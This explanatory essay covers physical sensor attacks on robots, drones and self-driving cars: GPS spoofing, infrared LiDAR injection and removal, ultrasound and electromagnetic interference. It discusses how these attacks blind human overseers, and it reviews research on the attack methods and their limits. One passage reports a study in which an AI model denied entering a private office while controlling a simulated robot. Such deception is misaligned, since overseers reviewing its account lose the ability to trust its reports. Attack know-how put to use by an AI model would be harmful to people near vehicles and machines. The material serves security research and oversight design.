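# Sensor signals that humans cannot perceive, and human oversight of robots and other embodied AI

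## How robots sense the world and what their overseers see

Robots, drones and self-driving vehicles depend on sensors that measure physical signals, such as radio waves from satellites, reflected laser light, sound, and the lag of a tiny weight inside a chip. People can perceive only some of these signals. Someone who sends a machine a false radio signal or a burst of infrared light may therefore change what it does while a person standing nearby sees and hears nothing unusual. Security researchers call this a sensor attack. Such attacks matter for human oversight, the practice of keeping a person in a position to watch, correct or stop a machine. An overseer normally judges a machine by comparing its behaviour with its surroundings, but during such an attack the overseer cannot perceive part of what drives that behaviour.

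### Embodied agents in late 2026

An embodied agent is an AI system that senses the physical world and acts in it through a body such as a robot, drone or vehicle. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, describes such an agent as a set of nested layers. Perception is at the center, surrounded by reasoning, planning and physical action, with functions such as long-term memory on the outside. Errors spread outward, so an agent that mistakes one object for another then reasons, plans and moves based on that mistake.

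*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "embodied AI" more strictly, reserving it for systems whose learned intelligence runs in a closed loop of perceiving, reasoning and acting. It calls a preprogrammed or remotely piloted machine a robot. This distinction matters less for sensors than for software, since a drone can carry the same satellite receiver whether it has a conventional autopilot or a large AI model on board. Either drone senses and acts in a physical loop. People can ignore a wrong sentence from a chatbot that misreads a photograph, but a vehicle that misreads the road is already moving, and as Feng and colleagues point out, physical dynamics can amplify the error before anything corrects it.

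The newest embodied agents run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written or spoken instructions directly into robot movements. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a typical arrangement from Google DeepMind, in which a vision-language-action model handles the movement while a separate reasoning model talks to people, plans the steps and tracks progress. When asked to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf, a humanoid robot walks to the table, picks up the can, carries it to the shelves and puts it in the bin. DeepMind also offers a smaller version that runs on the robot itself, for jobs where a network connection is slow or missing.

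DeepMind followed this with a successor in November 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) calls it the company's most capable vision-language-action model. Humanoids running it have picked loose metal brackets, sorted them and placed them in containers on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. According to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), they succeeded 96% of the time, but the project is still a proof of concept.

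General-purpose language models can also drive robots, but their success varies by task. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested them on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model had five practice runs per task, kept only the notes and code it had written, and was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 61 successes in 100 episodes, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 43. In every navigation episode, every model walked the robot to its goal without disturbing a package. Almost none could load a dishwasher, with only five dishes ending up in the rack in 90 attempts, and none finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

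Oversight of robots already matters, even though the general-purpose household robot is not here yet. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) notes that specialised machines already manufacture goods, drive passengers and patrol battlefields.

### What the sensors measure

The human eye detects light with wavelengths between roughly 380 and 700 nanometres (billionths of a metre), from violet to red. A young, healthy ear hears sounds from about 20 to 20,000 vibrations a second, and the upper limit falls with age. Radio waves, infrared light and ultrasound all lie outside these ranges. Most sensors on a modern robot work partly or wholly outside them too, and much of their value comes from this. A robot that could sense only what people sense would lose its way in fog and could not measure a distance to the centimetre.

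Satellite navigation, of which the American GPS is the best-known system, is the clearest case of a sensor signal that humans cannot perceive. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time of sending, and the receiver multiplies the signal's travel time by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. The receiver must solve for four unknowns, its three coordinates and the error of its inexpensive clock, so it needs at least four satellites. People cannot sense radio waves, so someone holding the receiver cannot see or hear any difference between a true signal and a false one.

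LiDAR measures distance by sending out a laser pulse, usually infrared, and timing its reflection. Half the round-trip distance is the distance to whatever reflected the pulse. The sensor repeats this in many directions to build a cloud of points in the shape of its surroundings. Infrared lies just past the red end of human vision, so a person standing next to a working LiDAR can see its housing but not the light it emits.

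Radar also times echoes, but it uses radio waves. It measures an object's speed from the change in the echo's frequency, much as a siren's pitch changes when an ambulance goes past. Fog and darkness affect radar far less than they affect a camera, but radar gives a coarser picture. People cannot perceive the outgoing radio waves or their echoes.

Inertial sensors are chips that measure acceleration or rotation, and machines use them for balance, navigation and steadying camera images. In one common type, a microscopic weight lags behind when the chip speeds up, and the chip measures the lag. In another, a vibrating part shifts sideways when the chip turns. A machine calculates position from acceleration by adding up the readings twice, so a small constant error *b* grows into a position error of ½*bt*² after a time *t*. Drones therefore rarely navigate on inertial sensors alone for long.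 The human inner ear also senses acceleration and rotation, but only those of a person's own head, so an overseer can see that a drone is tilting but cannot feel what its sensor measured.

Microphones turn changes in air pressure into a voltage, and robots use them mainly to take spoken commands. Many microphones also respond to some ultrasound, which humans cannot hear.

Of a robot's sensors, cameras are the closest to a human sense. A camera measures the light that lands on each point of a grid, usually through red, green and blue filters, and the resulting image looks to us like the scene. But the silicon sensor also responds to some infrared, which people cannot see. Manufacturers usually add a filter to block it, though some filters let more through than others. A camera's image can therefore differ from what a bystander sees, and people easily overlook this because the two match so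 closely.

Each of these sensors belongs to what one can call a perception channel, the whole route from a physical signal, through the sensor, to the data the agent uses. Most machines combine several channels into a single estimate of where they are and what is around them, which engineers call sensor fusion. A delivery robot might get its rough position from satellites, its short-term movement from inertial sensors and the location of obstacles from LiDAR. The combined estimate is usually better than any one sensor could provide, but an overseer looking at the robot's finished internal map cannot easily trace which sensors its position came from.

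### Spoofing and jamming

Spoofing imitates a genuine signal to make a sensor report something plausible but false, such as a position two streets away or an obstacle on an empty road. Jamming overwhelms a sensor so that it reports nothing useful. Why a sensor accepts a false signal depends on its physics and design, so the reason varies between sensors.

Jamming and spoofing look quite different to an overseer. Jamming usually leaves a trace: the position disappears, the picture goes white, or a warning comes on. The overseer may not know who or what caused the loss, but knows that there has been one. Successful spoofing leaves the instruments looking normal. However, a clumsy spoofing attempt may only make a receiver lose its position, and jamming can pass unnoticed if the software switches to a weaker sensor without alerting the overseer. Feng and colleagues likewise write that false GPS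 signals can either corrupt a machine's estimate of its location or disrupt it altogether. Their other standard example is LiDAR spoofing, which can impair the detection of obstacles.

Neither kind of attack alters the machine's software. An attacker who spoofs a sensor doesn't need to steal a password, because the false information enters through the sensor, just as real information does. Sensor attacks also differ from well-studied attacks that use visible objects, such as road signs that researchers have altered so that a vehicle's vision system misreads them. A person may not understand why an altered sign confuses the machine, but can inspect it and see that someone has tampered with it. A pulse of infrared light leaves no such object to inspect.

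A strange reading does not prove that anyone meant harm. Feng and colleagues observe that a hostile laser pulse and a chance reflection can cause the same failure in a LiDAR. Engineers have traditionally separated protection against random faults, which they call "safety", from protection against deliberate acts, which they call "security", but a person watching a car brake for an obstacle that does not exist cannot tell whether a fault or an attack caused it.

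### Where the overseer stands

An overseer is a person charged with watching, approving, correcting or later reviewing what an embodied agent does, and need not be the person who set the task. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) distinguish the person or institution that delegates authority to an AI system from the operator who approves, monitors or takes over on their behalf, and both from the people the system affects, who may have had no say in it. A pedestrian in front of a delivery robot belongs to the last group and may well be the first to see something go wrong, but usually has no controls for intervening.

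What overseers can know depends greatly on where they are. Someone near the machine, such as a factory worker beside a humanoid or a safety driver in a test car, sees the machine and its surroundings directly. If the robot swerves around an obstacle that is not there, this person can see that the floor is empty but not why the robot swerved.

A remote supervisor works through a display, which lets one person oversee a machine kilometres away or several machines at once. The display may also show things a bystander could not see, such as battery charge or the planned route. But nearly everything on it comes from sensors, usually the machine's own. The map, for example, shows the position that the machine has calculated for itself. If that calculation is wrong, the supervisor sees the same wrong position that the machine is using, with no discrepancy to reveal the error. Some displays also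 include information from outside the machine, such as images from a fixed camera on a factory wall or data from a ground radar that tracks aircraft. These can serve as an independent check, meaning a source of information that a given attack does not affect and that the overseer can read.

Other overseers approve actions before they happen. Zhu and Cai describe a range of authority, from systems that only recommend actions, to those that take reversible actions with approval, to those that act directly. Approval can be a strong safeguard against a bad plan, but the approver may have to rely on the robot's account of its surroundings. For example, a request to move a pallet along a clear aisle assumes that the aisle is clear, which the approver often has not checked and cannot check from an office. Some systems also let the agent decide when to ask. The Gemini Robotics 2 announcement describes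 a new benchmark that measures, among other things, whether the reasoning model requests human intervention when it is uncertain. Such requests help only if the model's uncertainty rises when the sensors are wrong, and a well-made false reading may give it no reason for doubt.

Reviewing logs afterwards gives an investigator time to compare the records of different sensors and look for the moment they diverge. But the log contains the sensors' readings, which may not match what was there. If the reviewer relies on the agent's own account of events, that account may also be false even when the sensor signals are accurate. Bhamidipaty and colleagues put five Claude models in charge of a simulated robot in six everyday situations. In one of them, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the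 situations to bring out failures, so the figure doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary use, but it is still a good reason to want evidence from outside the agent.

All of these people may have the power to intervene, but that power is less useful than it seems if nothing prompts them to use it. Zhu and Cai warn against treating the presence of a takeover button as proof of effective control.

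### A survey drone

Suppose a drone is photographing farmland to make a map. It flies itself along parallel lines, steering by satellite navigation, and takes a picture every few seconds. Its operator sits in a van some kilometres away with a screen. Half of the screen shows a map with the planned lines and an icon for the drone, and the other half shows the picture from the drone's camera.

The icon's position on the map comes from the drone's satellite receiver over a radio link, and the autopilot steers by the same position. Suppose the receiver starts reporting a position east of the true one. The autopilot corrects for the apparent drift by flying west until the reported position, and with it the icon, returns to the planned line. The drone itself is now west of that line, but the operator sees it on course because the autopilot's corrections keep the icon there.

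If someone had jammed the receiver instead, the operator would probably have seen a warning and a frozen icon, and could have taken over or recalled the drone.

Other overseers of the same flight would have different information. A colleague at the edge of the field might notice that the drone was flying over the wrong side of a hedge. A manager who approved the flight plan that morning would have seen no problem, because the plan was sound. An analyst who opened the flight log the next day would find positions along the planned lines. The photographs may carry the same false positions, since survey drones commonly tag each image with the position calculated by the receiver.

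The camera is a separate perception channel, so a false satellite signal does not change its picture, and the screen in the van still shows the ground that is really under the drone. To notice that the drone's reported position is wrong, the operator has to compare the two halves of the screen, know roughly what should be below at that point on the map, and trust the picture over an icon that looks normal. That might be easy over a village with a church and a crossroads, but among wheat fields the right view and the wrong one can look much the same.

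## Why sensors accept signals that people cannot perceive

The survey drone left its planned line because its receiver could not distinguish a false satellite signal from a true one. Microphones, gyroscopes and LiDARs have the same weakness, which comes more from how sensors work in general than from any one bad design.

### From a physical quantity to a number

Nearly every electronic sensor starts with a transducer, a part that turns a physical quantity such as light, heat or air pressure into a voltage. The voltage is usually weak and noisy, so an amplifier strengthens it and a filter removes frequencies the designers did not want. A converter then measures the voltage many times a second and outputs each measurement as a number, and the machine's software works only with these numbers.

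In 2020, Yan, Shin and colleagues pointed out in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", security researchers' term for a review of a field) that the more than 370 recorded types of sensor share most of these parts. They call the arrangement a "chain of blind trust", in which each part processes whatever the previous part delivers without checking that it is genuine. If a radio wave induces a voltage in a microphone's wiring, the amplifier strengthens it just as it would a voltage produced by a voice.

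Jiang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of more than 80 papers on electromagnetic interference, write the voltage that reaches the converter as a sum:

*V*(*t*) = *V*<sub>true</sub>(*t*) + *T*(*V*<sub>adv</sub>(*t*))

Here *V*<sub>true</sub> is the voltage that the real quantity produces and *V*<sub>adv</sub> is the attacker's signal. *T* represents how the attacker's signal changes on the way in because of factors such as distance, angle and the device's casing. A metal casing generally lets less through than a plastic one, so a false signal can be present and still be too weak to matter.

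The converter measures only the total of the true and false signals. A reading of 5 might be a true 5 with nothing added, or a true 3 plus a false 2, and measuring the total more precisely does not help to distinguish the two cases. *Sensor Security* (Barua and Al Faruque, 2022) describes the same problem one step earlier, where the false signal reaches the transducer together with the real one. The transducer converts both, and the machine's controller has to act on the result because it cannot authenticate it.

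### The limits of cryptography

A digital signature can show that a reading came from a particular sensor and that nobody changed it on the way. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, 2020) states that modern cryptography has mostly solved the problem of secure communication between digital devices, but that there is no way to authenticate the measurement itself. If the voltage was already false when the converter measured it, the sensor will put a valid signature on a false number. An overseer who sees a "verified" mark beside a reading therefore knows where it came from but not whether it is true.

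Putting the transducer, converter and signing circuit on a single chip does not solve this either. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen note that sound has disturbed gyroscopes and accelerometers with only digital outputs.

Satellite navigation is a partial exception, because people design the genuine signal and can sign the message it carries, as Europe's Galileo system does. Sound, heat and acceleration carry no message to sign. However, *A Systematic Study of Physical Sensor Attack Hardness*, a 2024 paper by Kim, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues on drones and other robotic vehicles, reports that other researchers deceived satellite receivers without modifying the authenticated messages. A signature protects a message's contents but not its arrival time, which the receiver uses to calculate distance.

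### In-band and out-of-band signals

An in-band signal is of the type and within the range that a sensor is designed to measure. False satellite signals are in-band because a navigation receiver is designed to pick up that kind of radio wave. They compete with genuine signals that are extremely faint by the time they reach the ground. False laser pulses aimed at a LiDAR are also in-band, and the sensor can mistake them for echoes of its own pulses. In both cases, the hardware works as intended but receives counterfeit input from an attacker.

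An out-of-band signal is one that a sensor responds to even though its designers did not mean it to measure that signal. For example, a microphone meant for speech can register ultrasound. Attacks that use these signals depend on imperfections in the hardware, so in principle a better sensor could resist them.

Someone can also fool a machine by changing the quantity it measures. In an example from Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, if someone holds a flame to a thermometer, the thermometer correctly shows a high temperature. They leave such cases out of their survey, and Yan and colleagues likewise exclude warming a temperature sensor with a hairdryer.

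Whether people can perceive a signal does not depend on whether it is in-band for the sensor. An infrared pulse is in-band for a LiDAR but invisible to a bystander. Sound that shakes a gyroscope is out-of-band, and a bystander will hear it if its frequency is within the range of human hearing. Yan and colleagues point out that even ultrasound can create audible by-products at high power.

The original papers use "in-band" and "out-of-band" differently. Yan and colleagues, and later Barua and Al Faruque, define "in-band" by frequency alone. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen also count a signal as out-of-band if it enters by a route other than the one the sensor uses for measuring. In a well-known 2013 experiment, researchers used radio interference to deceive implanted heart devices. As a result of the different definitions, the first two papers classify this experiment as in-band and the third classifies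 it as out-of-band.

### A model of unintended responses

*SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the most general account of out-of-band signals, defining them by the kind of energy involved as well as its range. Its model excludes false LiDAR pulses because they are in-band. A microphone can illustrate all three of the model's functions.

The first is the intended mapping, *y* = *f*(*x*), where *x* is the input and *y* the output. For the microphone, *x* is audible sound and *y* is a recording of it.

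The second is the out-of-range response, *f*′(*x*). (The prime marks a separate function and has nothing to do with derivatives.) Here the input is still sound, but outside the range that the designers planned for, such as ultrasound, to which the microphone's moving parts respond all the same. An ideal amplifier would then multiply the resulting voltage by a constant. Real components behave more like

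*f*′(*x*) = *a*<sub>0</sub> + *a*<sub>1</sub>*x* + *a*<sub>2</sub>*x*² + …

and the squared and higher terms create frequencies that were not in the input. Some of these can fall within the range of speech. The recording may then contain a voice command that nobody in the room heard.

An input can also be out of range because it is too strong. Above some limit *x*<sub>max</sub>, the output stops rising and stays at a constant, *f*′(*x*) = *c*, which engineers call saturation. Very bright light blinds an optical sensor this way, which is closer to jamming than to spoofing.

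The third function is the cross-field response, *g*(*z*), in which the input *z* is a different kind of energy from the one the sensor is meant to measure. For example, laser light can make some microphones register sound. Xiao and colleagues explain that the light produces heat, the heat produces movement, and the microphone turns the movement into a voltage as it normally would. The false output then adds to the intended one or distorts it. They also use *g* for leaks in the opposite direction, such as radio emissions from wires that reveal a sensor's data, but these threaten privacy and do not change the sensor's reading.

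Xiao and colleagues sort physical signals into seven forms (acoustic, optical, mechanical, thermal, magnetic, electromagnetic and electrical) and draw up a seven-by-seven table of conversions between them. A sensor is vulnerable to a signal if some chain of conversions in the table turns that signal into a voltage that the sensor reports. I find this the most useful part of the model because it explains why a device can respond to a signal that seems unrelated to its purpose.

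Manufacturers could look for such paths and close them, but Xiao and colleagues write that manufacturers mostly test a sensor's accuracy with the signals it is supposed to measure, and that data sheets leave out its unintended responses. Tests for electromagnetic compatibility cover some interference, but only in limited ranges. A more sensitive sensor also picks up unwanted signals more easily, while filters and shielding can add cost and weaken the wanted signal.

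A signal can fool a sensor only if the sensor converts it efficiently enough to affect the reading. Ordinary radio interference, for example, rarely works against the microscopic moving parts in inertial sensors. Xiao and colleagues suppose that those parts are too small to pick it up.

### When a false reading changes behaviour

In a very simple machine, a false reading leads straight to a false action. A lamp that switches on in the dark will switch on at noon if its light sensor reports darkness. Most robots are more complicated than this. Jiang and colleagues describe a machine's next state as a function of its previous state and the latest reading:

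State[*n*] = *P*(State[*n* − 1], Samp[*n*])

The same false reading can therefore have different effects at different times. For example, a false report of an obstacle may make a moving vehicle brake, but a parked one will stay where it is.

Many machines use feedback control, in which they repeatedly measure their own state, compare it with a target and correct the difference. Xiao and colleagues find that this gives some protection against false signals. Feedback controllers already have to cope with gusts of wind and noisy sensors, so they tolerate a good deal of false noise. For example, sound can make a drone's gyroscope report a rapid back-and-forth rotation, but flight controllers are immune to most such oscillations because the error reverses before the drone has time to move far in one direction.

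Feedback also makes readings predictable. After a controller commands a left turn, its sensors should soon measure one. If they measure something very different, the controller can raise an alarm or switch to a fail-safe mode. But a wrong reading that stays close to the predicted one may not set off an alarm, and the fail-safe mode may be faulty. Kim and colleagues found that design flaws in the vehicles' fail-safe logic made four of the attacks they studied possible.

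A steady error is harder for feedback control to handle. Suppose the true state is *s*, the target is *r*, and an attacker adds a constant error *e* to the sensor's reading. The controller keeps correcting until the reading, *s* + *e*, equals *r*, so the true state settles at *r* − *e*. A heater set to 37 degrees whose thermometer reads 3 degrees too high will hold the room at 34 while its display shows 37. A better controller reproduces the error more exactly. Likewise, the survey drone's icon sat on the planned line because the autopilot had steered the drone itself off that line.

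With inertial sensors, the corrections can themselves be dangerous. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a stabiliser, which counteracts the movements its sensors report. If those movements are false, it shakes the thing it was supposed to hold still. Errors also build up when a sensor measures a rate of change. A gyroscope that falsely reports a turn of one degree a second will put the calculated heading off by 60 degrees after a minute, unless another sensor corrects it. Many robots have other sensors that might correct it, but how well this sensor fusion protects them is a question about defences.

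When a neural network processes sensor data before a decision is made, an attacker who can alter the data still cannot easily predict how the network will interpret it. Limited corruption often does not affect the network's output, because the network can pick out the useful information around it. Voice commands that attackers replay through ultrasound may reach the microphone but fail an AI check of who is speaking.

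A network can make mistakes that no designer foresaw. Xiao and colleagues cite work in which an object detector misclassified a cluster of false LiDAR points, even though it had far fewer points than one would expect from a real obstacle. Researchers have also used automated searches to find signals that a network will misread, though this is harder when they cannot inspect the network. Most of this evidence concerns systems that label objects or recognise voices, so it doesn't directly show how a vision-language-action model would respond.

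### Images that people see but read differently

Computer-vision researchers have long studied another way of fooling machines, the adversarial image, which contains many tiny changes calculated to make a neural network mistake, say, a vase for a cat. Xiao and colleagues exclude these attacks because the error arises in interpreting the image and can occur even when the camera works correctly. People receive the same picture as the machine but usually don't mistake the vase for a cat.

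People may still be slightly influenced by image changes that they cannot perceive. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) describes experiments at Google DeepMind in which people saw two altered versions of one photograph. One pair showed an omelette, with one version altered to make a neural network classify it as a cat and the other as a truck. When asked which looked more like a cat, participants typically felt that they were choosing at random, but they picked the "cat" version slightly more often than chance.

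*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes the full study. In the experiment with pairs like the omelettes, 389 people took part online and could look for as long as they liked. The smallest alterations changed no pixel by more than 2 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. With these, people chose the version that the machine's error predicted on 52% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A neural network not used to design the alterations chose that version on 85.3% of trials. When the researchers asked about the other target, such as the truck, people's choices from the same pair shifted accordingly, so they were not merely picking the more distorted picture.

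Earlier results had conflicted. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often anticipate how a machine would label such pictures. Dujmović and colleagues (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that the agreement was weak and fell to near chance once they controlled for which images and answer options were used. Veerabadran and colleagues used subtler alterations and ran several control experiments, which make a good case that the effect is real, though very small. It appeared when people had to choose between two nearly identical pictures, neither of which showed the thing in question, a task very different from an overseer's usual one. When people classified single altered images, they made relatively few errors.

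A person looking at the scene can therefore tell fairly reliably when a machine has misread an altered image. When the signal is an infrared pulse or ultrasound, the person cannot perceive it and has to judge from the machine's behaviour alone.

### What the physics leaves open

We cannot tell how often people send a signal from the fact that a sensor can respond to it. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen wrote that out-of-band attacks had so far taken place openly only in laboratories. Their statement does not cover false satellite signals, which they class as in-band. Jiang and colleagues report that the number of published electromagnetic attacks has grown almost exponentially over the past 20 years, but this mostly reflects the activity of researchers, who publish when they find a weakness.

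It is also hard to tell at what distance an attack would work. According to Jiang and colleagues, most electromagnetic demonstrations still require the attacker to be close to the device or to have physical access to it. Researchers often assume, largely without verification, that stronger equipment would extend the range.

Kim and colleagues tested 12 well-known attacks on robotic vehicles and at first failed to reproduce six of them. The attacks needed an average of 4.4 prerequisites each, in the vehicle's hardware, software or surroundings, and the original papers had not reported many of these. Once the researchers met the prerequisites and tuned the attacks, 11 of the 12 succeeded. They then examined 30,059 logs from real users and found that, on average, about 57% of the vehicles' configurations met the conditions for an attack.

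Kim and colleagues tested the prerequisites in simulation, and their 12 attacks included "worst-case" versions, which were more powerful than anything researchers had demonstrated on real hardware. The 57% figure therefore estimates the share of vehicles that would be vulnerable to a capable attacker, not the share that have ever encountered one.

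## Tests with infrared light on LiDAR and cameras

Researchers have tested infrared attacks on LiDAR since 2015, at first on a single sensor a metre or so away and more recently on cars travelling at 60 km/h. The attacks exploit the way a LiDAR calculates distance:

*d* = *ct*/2

Here *c* is the speed of light, about 300 million metres a second, and *t* is the time between sending a pulse and receiving its echo. Light travels 60 metres in 200 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), so an echo received after that time comes from an object 30 metres away. A program called an object detector then searches the resulting point cloud for shapes such as cars and pedestrians.

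If the nearest real surface is a wall 30 metres away, but a stronger false pulse reaches the sensor 100 nanoseconds after it fires, the sensor records a point at 15 metres. An injection attack uses enough false points, in suitable directions, to form the outline of a car on an empty road. A removal attack moves a real object's points to random distances, or so close that the sensor discards them as bad readings. The object still reflects light, but its shape is missing from the point cloud, so the detector doesn't find it.

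A bystander cannot see the false pulses, and a remote supervisor's display may not reveal the attack either. Jamming a LiDAR by flooding it with light makes the raw point cloud look like noise, but a screen that shows only detected objects would show a clear road.

### From ten false points to thousands

*LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) traces these attacks back to a 2015 experiment by Petit and colleagues, who sent a LiDAR's own pulses back to it and created at least 200 false points. The false points could appear only in the direction of the attacker's device and no closer than it. Shin and colleagues overcame both limits in 2017 by predicting the sensor's scanning pattern, but they created only about 10 false points. They also made a metal plate about 40 centimetres across disappear from the LiDAR's readings for less than four seconds.

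A real car at close range produces about 2,000 points in a LiDAR scan, so from 2019 researchers looked for much smaller patterns that an object detector would mistake for a vehicle. Sixty points were enough in 2019, and a 2020 study used 200. These studies mainly tested perception software. The researchers assumed that an attacker could place each false point precisely, which nobody had yet demonstrated on a physical sensor.

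Research on removing objects from LiDAR data also moved from assumed attacks to physical ones. In *Object Removal Attacks on LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*, Hau, Co and colleagues (2021) assumed an attacker controlled up to 200 points and studied whether moving a real object's points would make a detector miss it. In *You Can't See Me*, which appeared at a security conference in 2023, Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2022) removed points from a physical sensor by exploiting the filter that discards very close readings. They could remove about 4,000 points, enough to hide a pedestrian, and tried the attack on a target moving at up to 5 km/h.

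*Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on LiDAR, describes another project from 2023, PLA-LiDAR, which made sensors detect nonexistent objects and miss real ones. The project's researchers tested an attack from one moving vehicle on another, but the two drove side by side, so the sensor hardly moved relative to the attacker.

### Nine sensors compared

Nearly all of these experiments used the same LiDAR, the Velodyne VLP-16 from 2016. In a study presented at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) in 2024, Sato and colleagues examined nine models, three older and six newer, and reported their main measurements for seven. Most of the newer models vary the timing of their pulses or mark them with a simple code, features that manufacturers added to stop neighbouring LiDARs from interfering with each other.

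On the VLP-16, the researchers injected more than 6,000 false points across over 80 degrees of its view, enough to draw a whole car, so an attacker would no longer need to exploit a weakness in the detector. But the VLP-16 was the only one of the seven sensors on which they could draw a shape of their choice. On the newer ones they could only scatter false points, from 28 on one model to more than 19,000 on another. We can infer little about that first model's design from the figure of 28, because the researchers had no laser that matched its unusual wavelength.

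They then used the measured errors to simulate injection attacks on five object detectors. Without varied pulse timing, the detectors reported the false car in 80% to 100% of cases. Varying the timing lowered the averages to between 16% and 34%. The training data mattered at least as much. With varied timing, one detector still reported the false car every time after training on one dataset, but only 10% of the time after training on another.

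Sato and colleagues suggest a reason for this. Some versions of the detector report a car from as few as 10 points, which helps when a real car is mostly hidden. This sensitivity also makes it easy to create a phantom car by adding false points, but harder to hide a real car by removing points. Retraining a detector to ignore phantom cars may therefore make it more likely to miss real ones.

To make objects disappear from the sensor's view, the researchers introduced a flooding method that does not require predicting the sensor's scan. It worked on most of the newer sensors as well as the older ones. In a physical test, it hid five real cars in front of the sensor for more than 10 seconds from a detector in Apollo, Baidu's open-source self-driving software.

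To see whether such gaps would cause a crash, they simulated a car driven by Apollo software approaching a sedan at 40 km/h. With three of the four modelled sensors, the car hit the sedan in all ten trials when the attack began at least 18 metres away. When the attack began at 10 metres, the car crashed in at most one of ten trials, presumably because it had already started to brake. With the fourth sensor, the Hesai XT32, which codes its pulses, the car never crashed. The detector sometimes missed the sedan even with this sensor, but the software also tracks objects from one scan to the next, which probably bridged the gaps.

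The study tested physical sensors and perception programs, but it tested whole vehicles only in simulation. Its physical attacks took place within about 10 metres of a stationary sensor.

### Do laboratory conditions flatter the attacker?

Aiming at a LiDAR is harder on a road than in a laboratory, where the sensor stands still a few metres away and the researchers have plenty of time. On a road, the sensor is a small, fast-moving target, and at 100 metres a slight error in aim can make the beam miss by metres. A removal attack also has to work for many scans in a row, since a car that detects a pedestrian even briefly may start to brake.

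Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tried to answer this objection in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (NDSS 2025). They list physical tests by other teams, in which no target passed the attacker at more than 5 km/h. In 2024 they had published their own early tests on moving vehicles, at speeds below 60 km/h. For the full study, they built a roadside device that finds and follows a LiDAR automatically. On a closed private road, a person drove a car with a LiDAR on its roof towards a pedestrian who stood two metres to the side of the lane. The team made four runs at each of six speeds, from 10 to 60 km/h. The attack began when the car was about 110 metres from the device, and the team measured its effect over the last 70 metres before the pedestrian.

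They also recorded how often the detector found the pedestrian without an attack, so the attack's effect can be separated from ordinary misses. The table shows how often the detector missed the pedestrian when using two newer sensors, the Livox Horizon and the Hesai AT128. The attack figures are for 60 km/h.

| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, no attack | Horizon, attack | AT128, no attack | AT128, attack |
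|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

In the Horizon tests, the attack hid the pedestrian almost completely until the car was about 20 metres away. A car at 60 km/h needs about that distance to brake, not counting the driver's reaction time. Higher speeds did not make the attack noticeably less effective.

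The AT128 results are more mixed. Beyond 50 metres, the detector always found the pedestrian without the attack and never found them under attack. Between 20 and 30 metres, it missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without the attack, so an "attack success rate" of 50% there shows no effect. In the last 10 metres, it missed the pedestrian less often under attack than without one, which suggests the short-range figures are unreliable.

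The AT128 codes its pulses, and the researchers attacked it with a modified method that relies on some knowledge of how the sensor scans. The same method worked against the XT32, which had prevented every simulated crash in the earlier study, so a sensor that resists known attacks may not resist later ones. In a stationary outdoor test, the method hid a real car 12 metres away with a 98% success rate over 15 seconds.

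A person was driving in the high-speed runs, so these tests show what happened to the sensor and the detector but not how a self-driving car would have reacted. To test the reaction, the team used a small development vehicle controlled by Autoware, another open-source self-driving program. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped seven metres short of an inflatable mock car. During a removal attack, it drove into the mock car. In a separate test, a false wall made it stop and stay there for as long as the attack lasted. These are the only tests here of a complete self-driving vehicle. They were run at low speeds, up to 5 km/h for removal and 15 km/h for injection, and the vehicle had an older LiDAR.

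The objection about aiming no longer holds, because in the moving-vehicle tests the device hit a small sensor travelling at 60 km/h from much further away than before. The tests don't show whether an attack on a commercial robotaxi would succeed. The road was straight and flat, the researchers knew the height of the LiDAR, and no test combined high speed, a newer sensor and self-driving software in control. A robotaxi might also detect the pedestrian with its cameras or radar. Sato and colleagues reply that the most automated vehicles rely heavily on LiDAR and that other sensors also have weaknesses. They acknowledge that companies such as Waymo may have countermeasures. They reported their findings to makers of self-driving vehicles before publishing.

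So far the high-speed evidence comes from one team. *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025), a journal article on the same subject, was written by the same nine people. Independent replication would be valuable, especially since Kim and colleagues at first failed to reproduce half of the 12 attacks on robotic vehicles they examined.

The NDSS 2025 team did not analyse data from human subjects, so we do not know what the driver or the pedestrian noticed. The attack does not affect human sight, so a safety driver in a self-driving car would see the pedestrian normally. The only clue would be that the car was not slowing down. At 60 km/h, a car covers the distance from 70 metres to 20 metres in three seconds.

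### Robots that lose their position

Robots also use LiDAR to work out where they are. A program lines up each new scan with earlier ones and calculates from the difference how far the robot has moved. False points can misalign the scans, so that the program calculates a movement that never took place.

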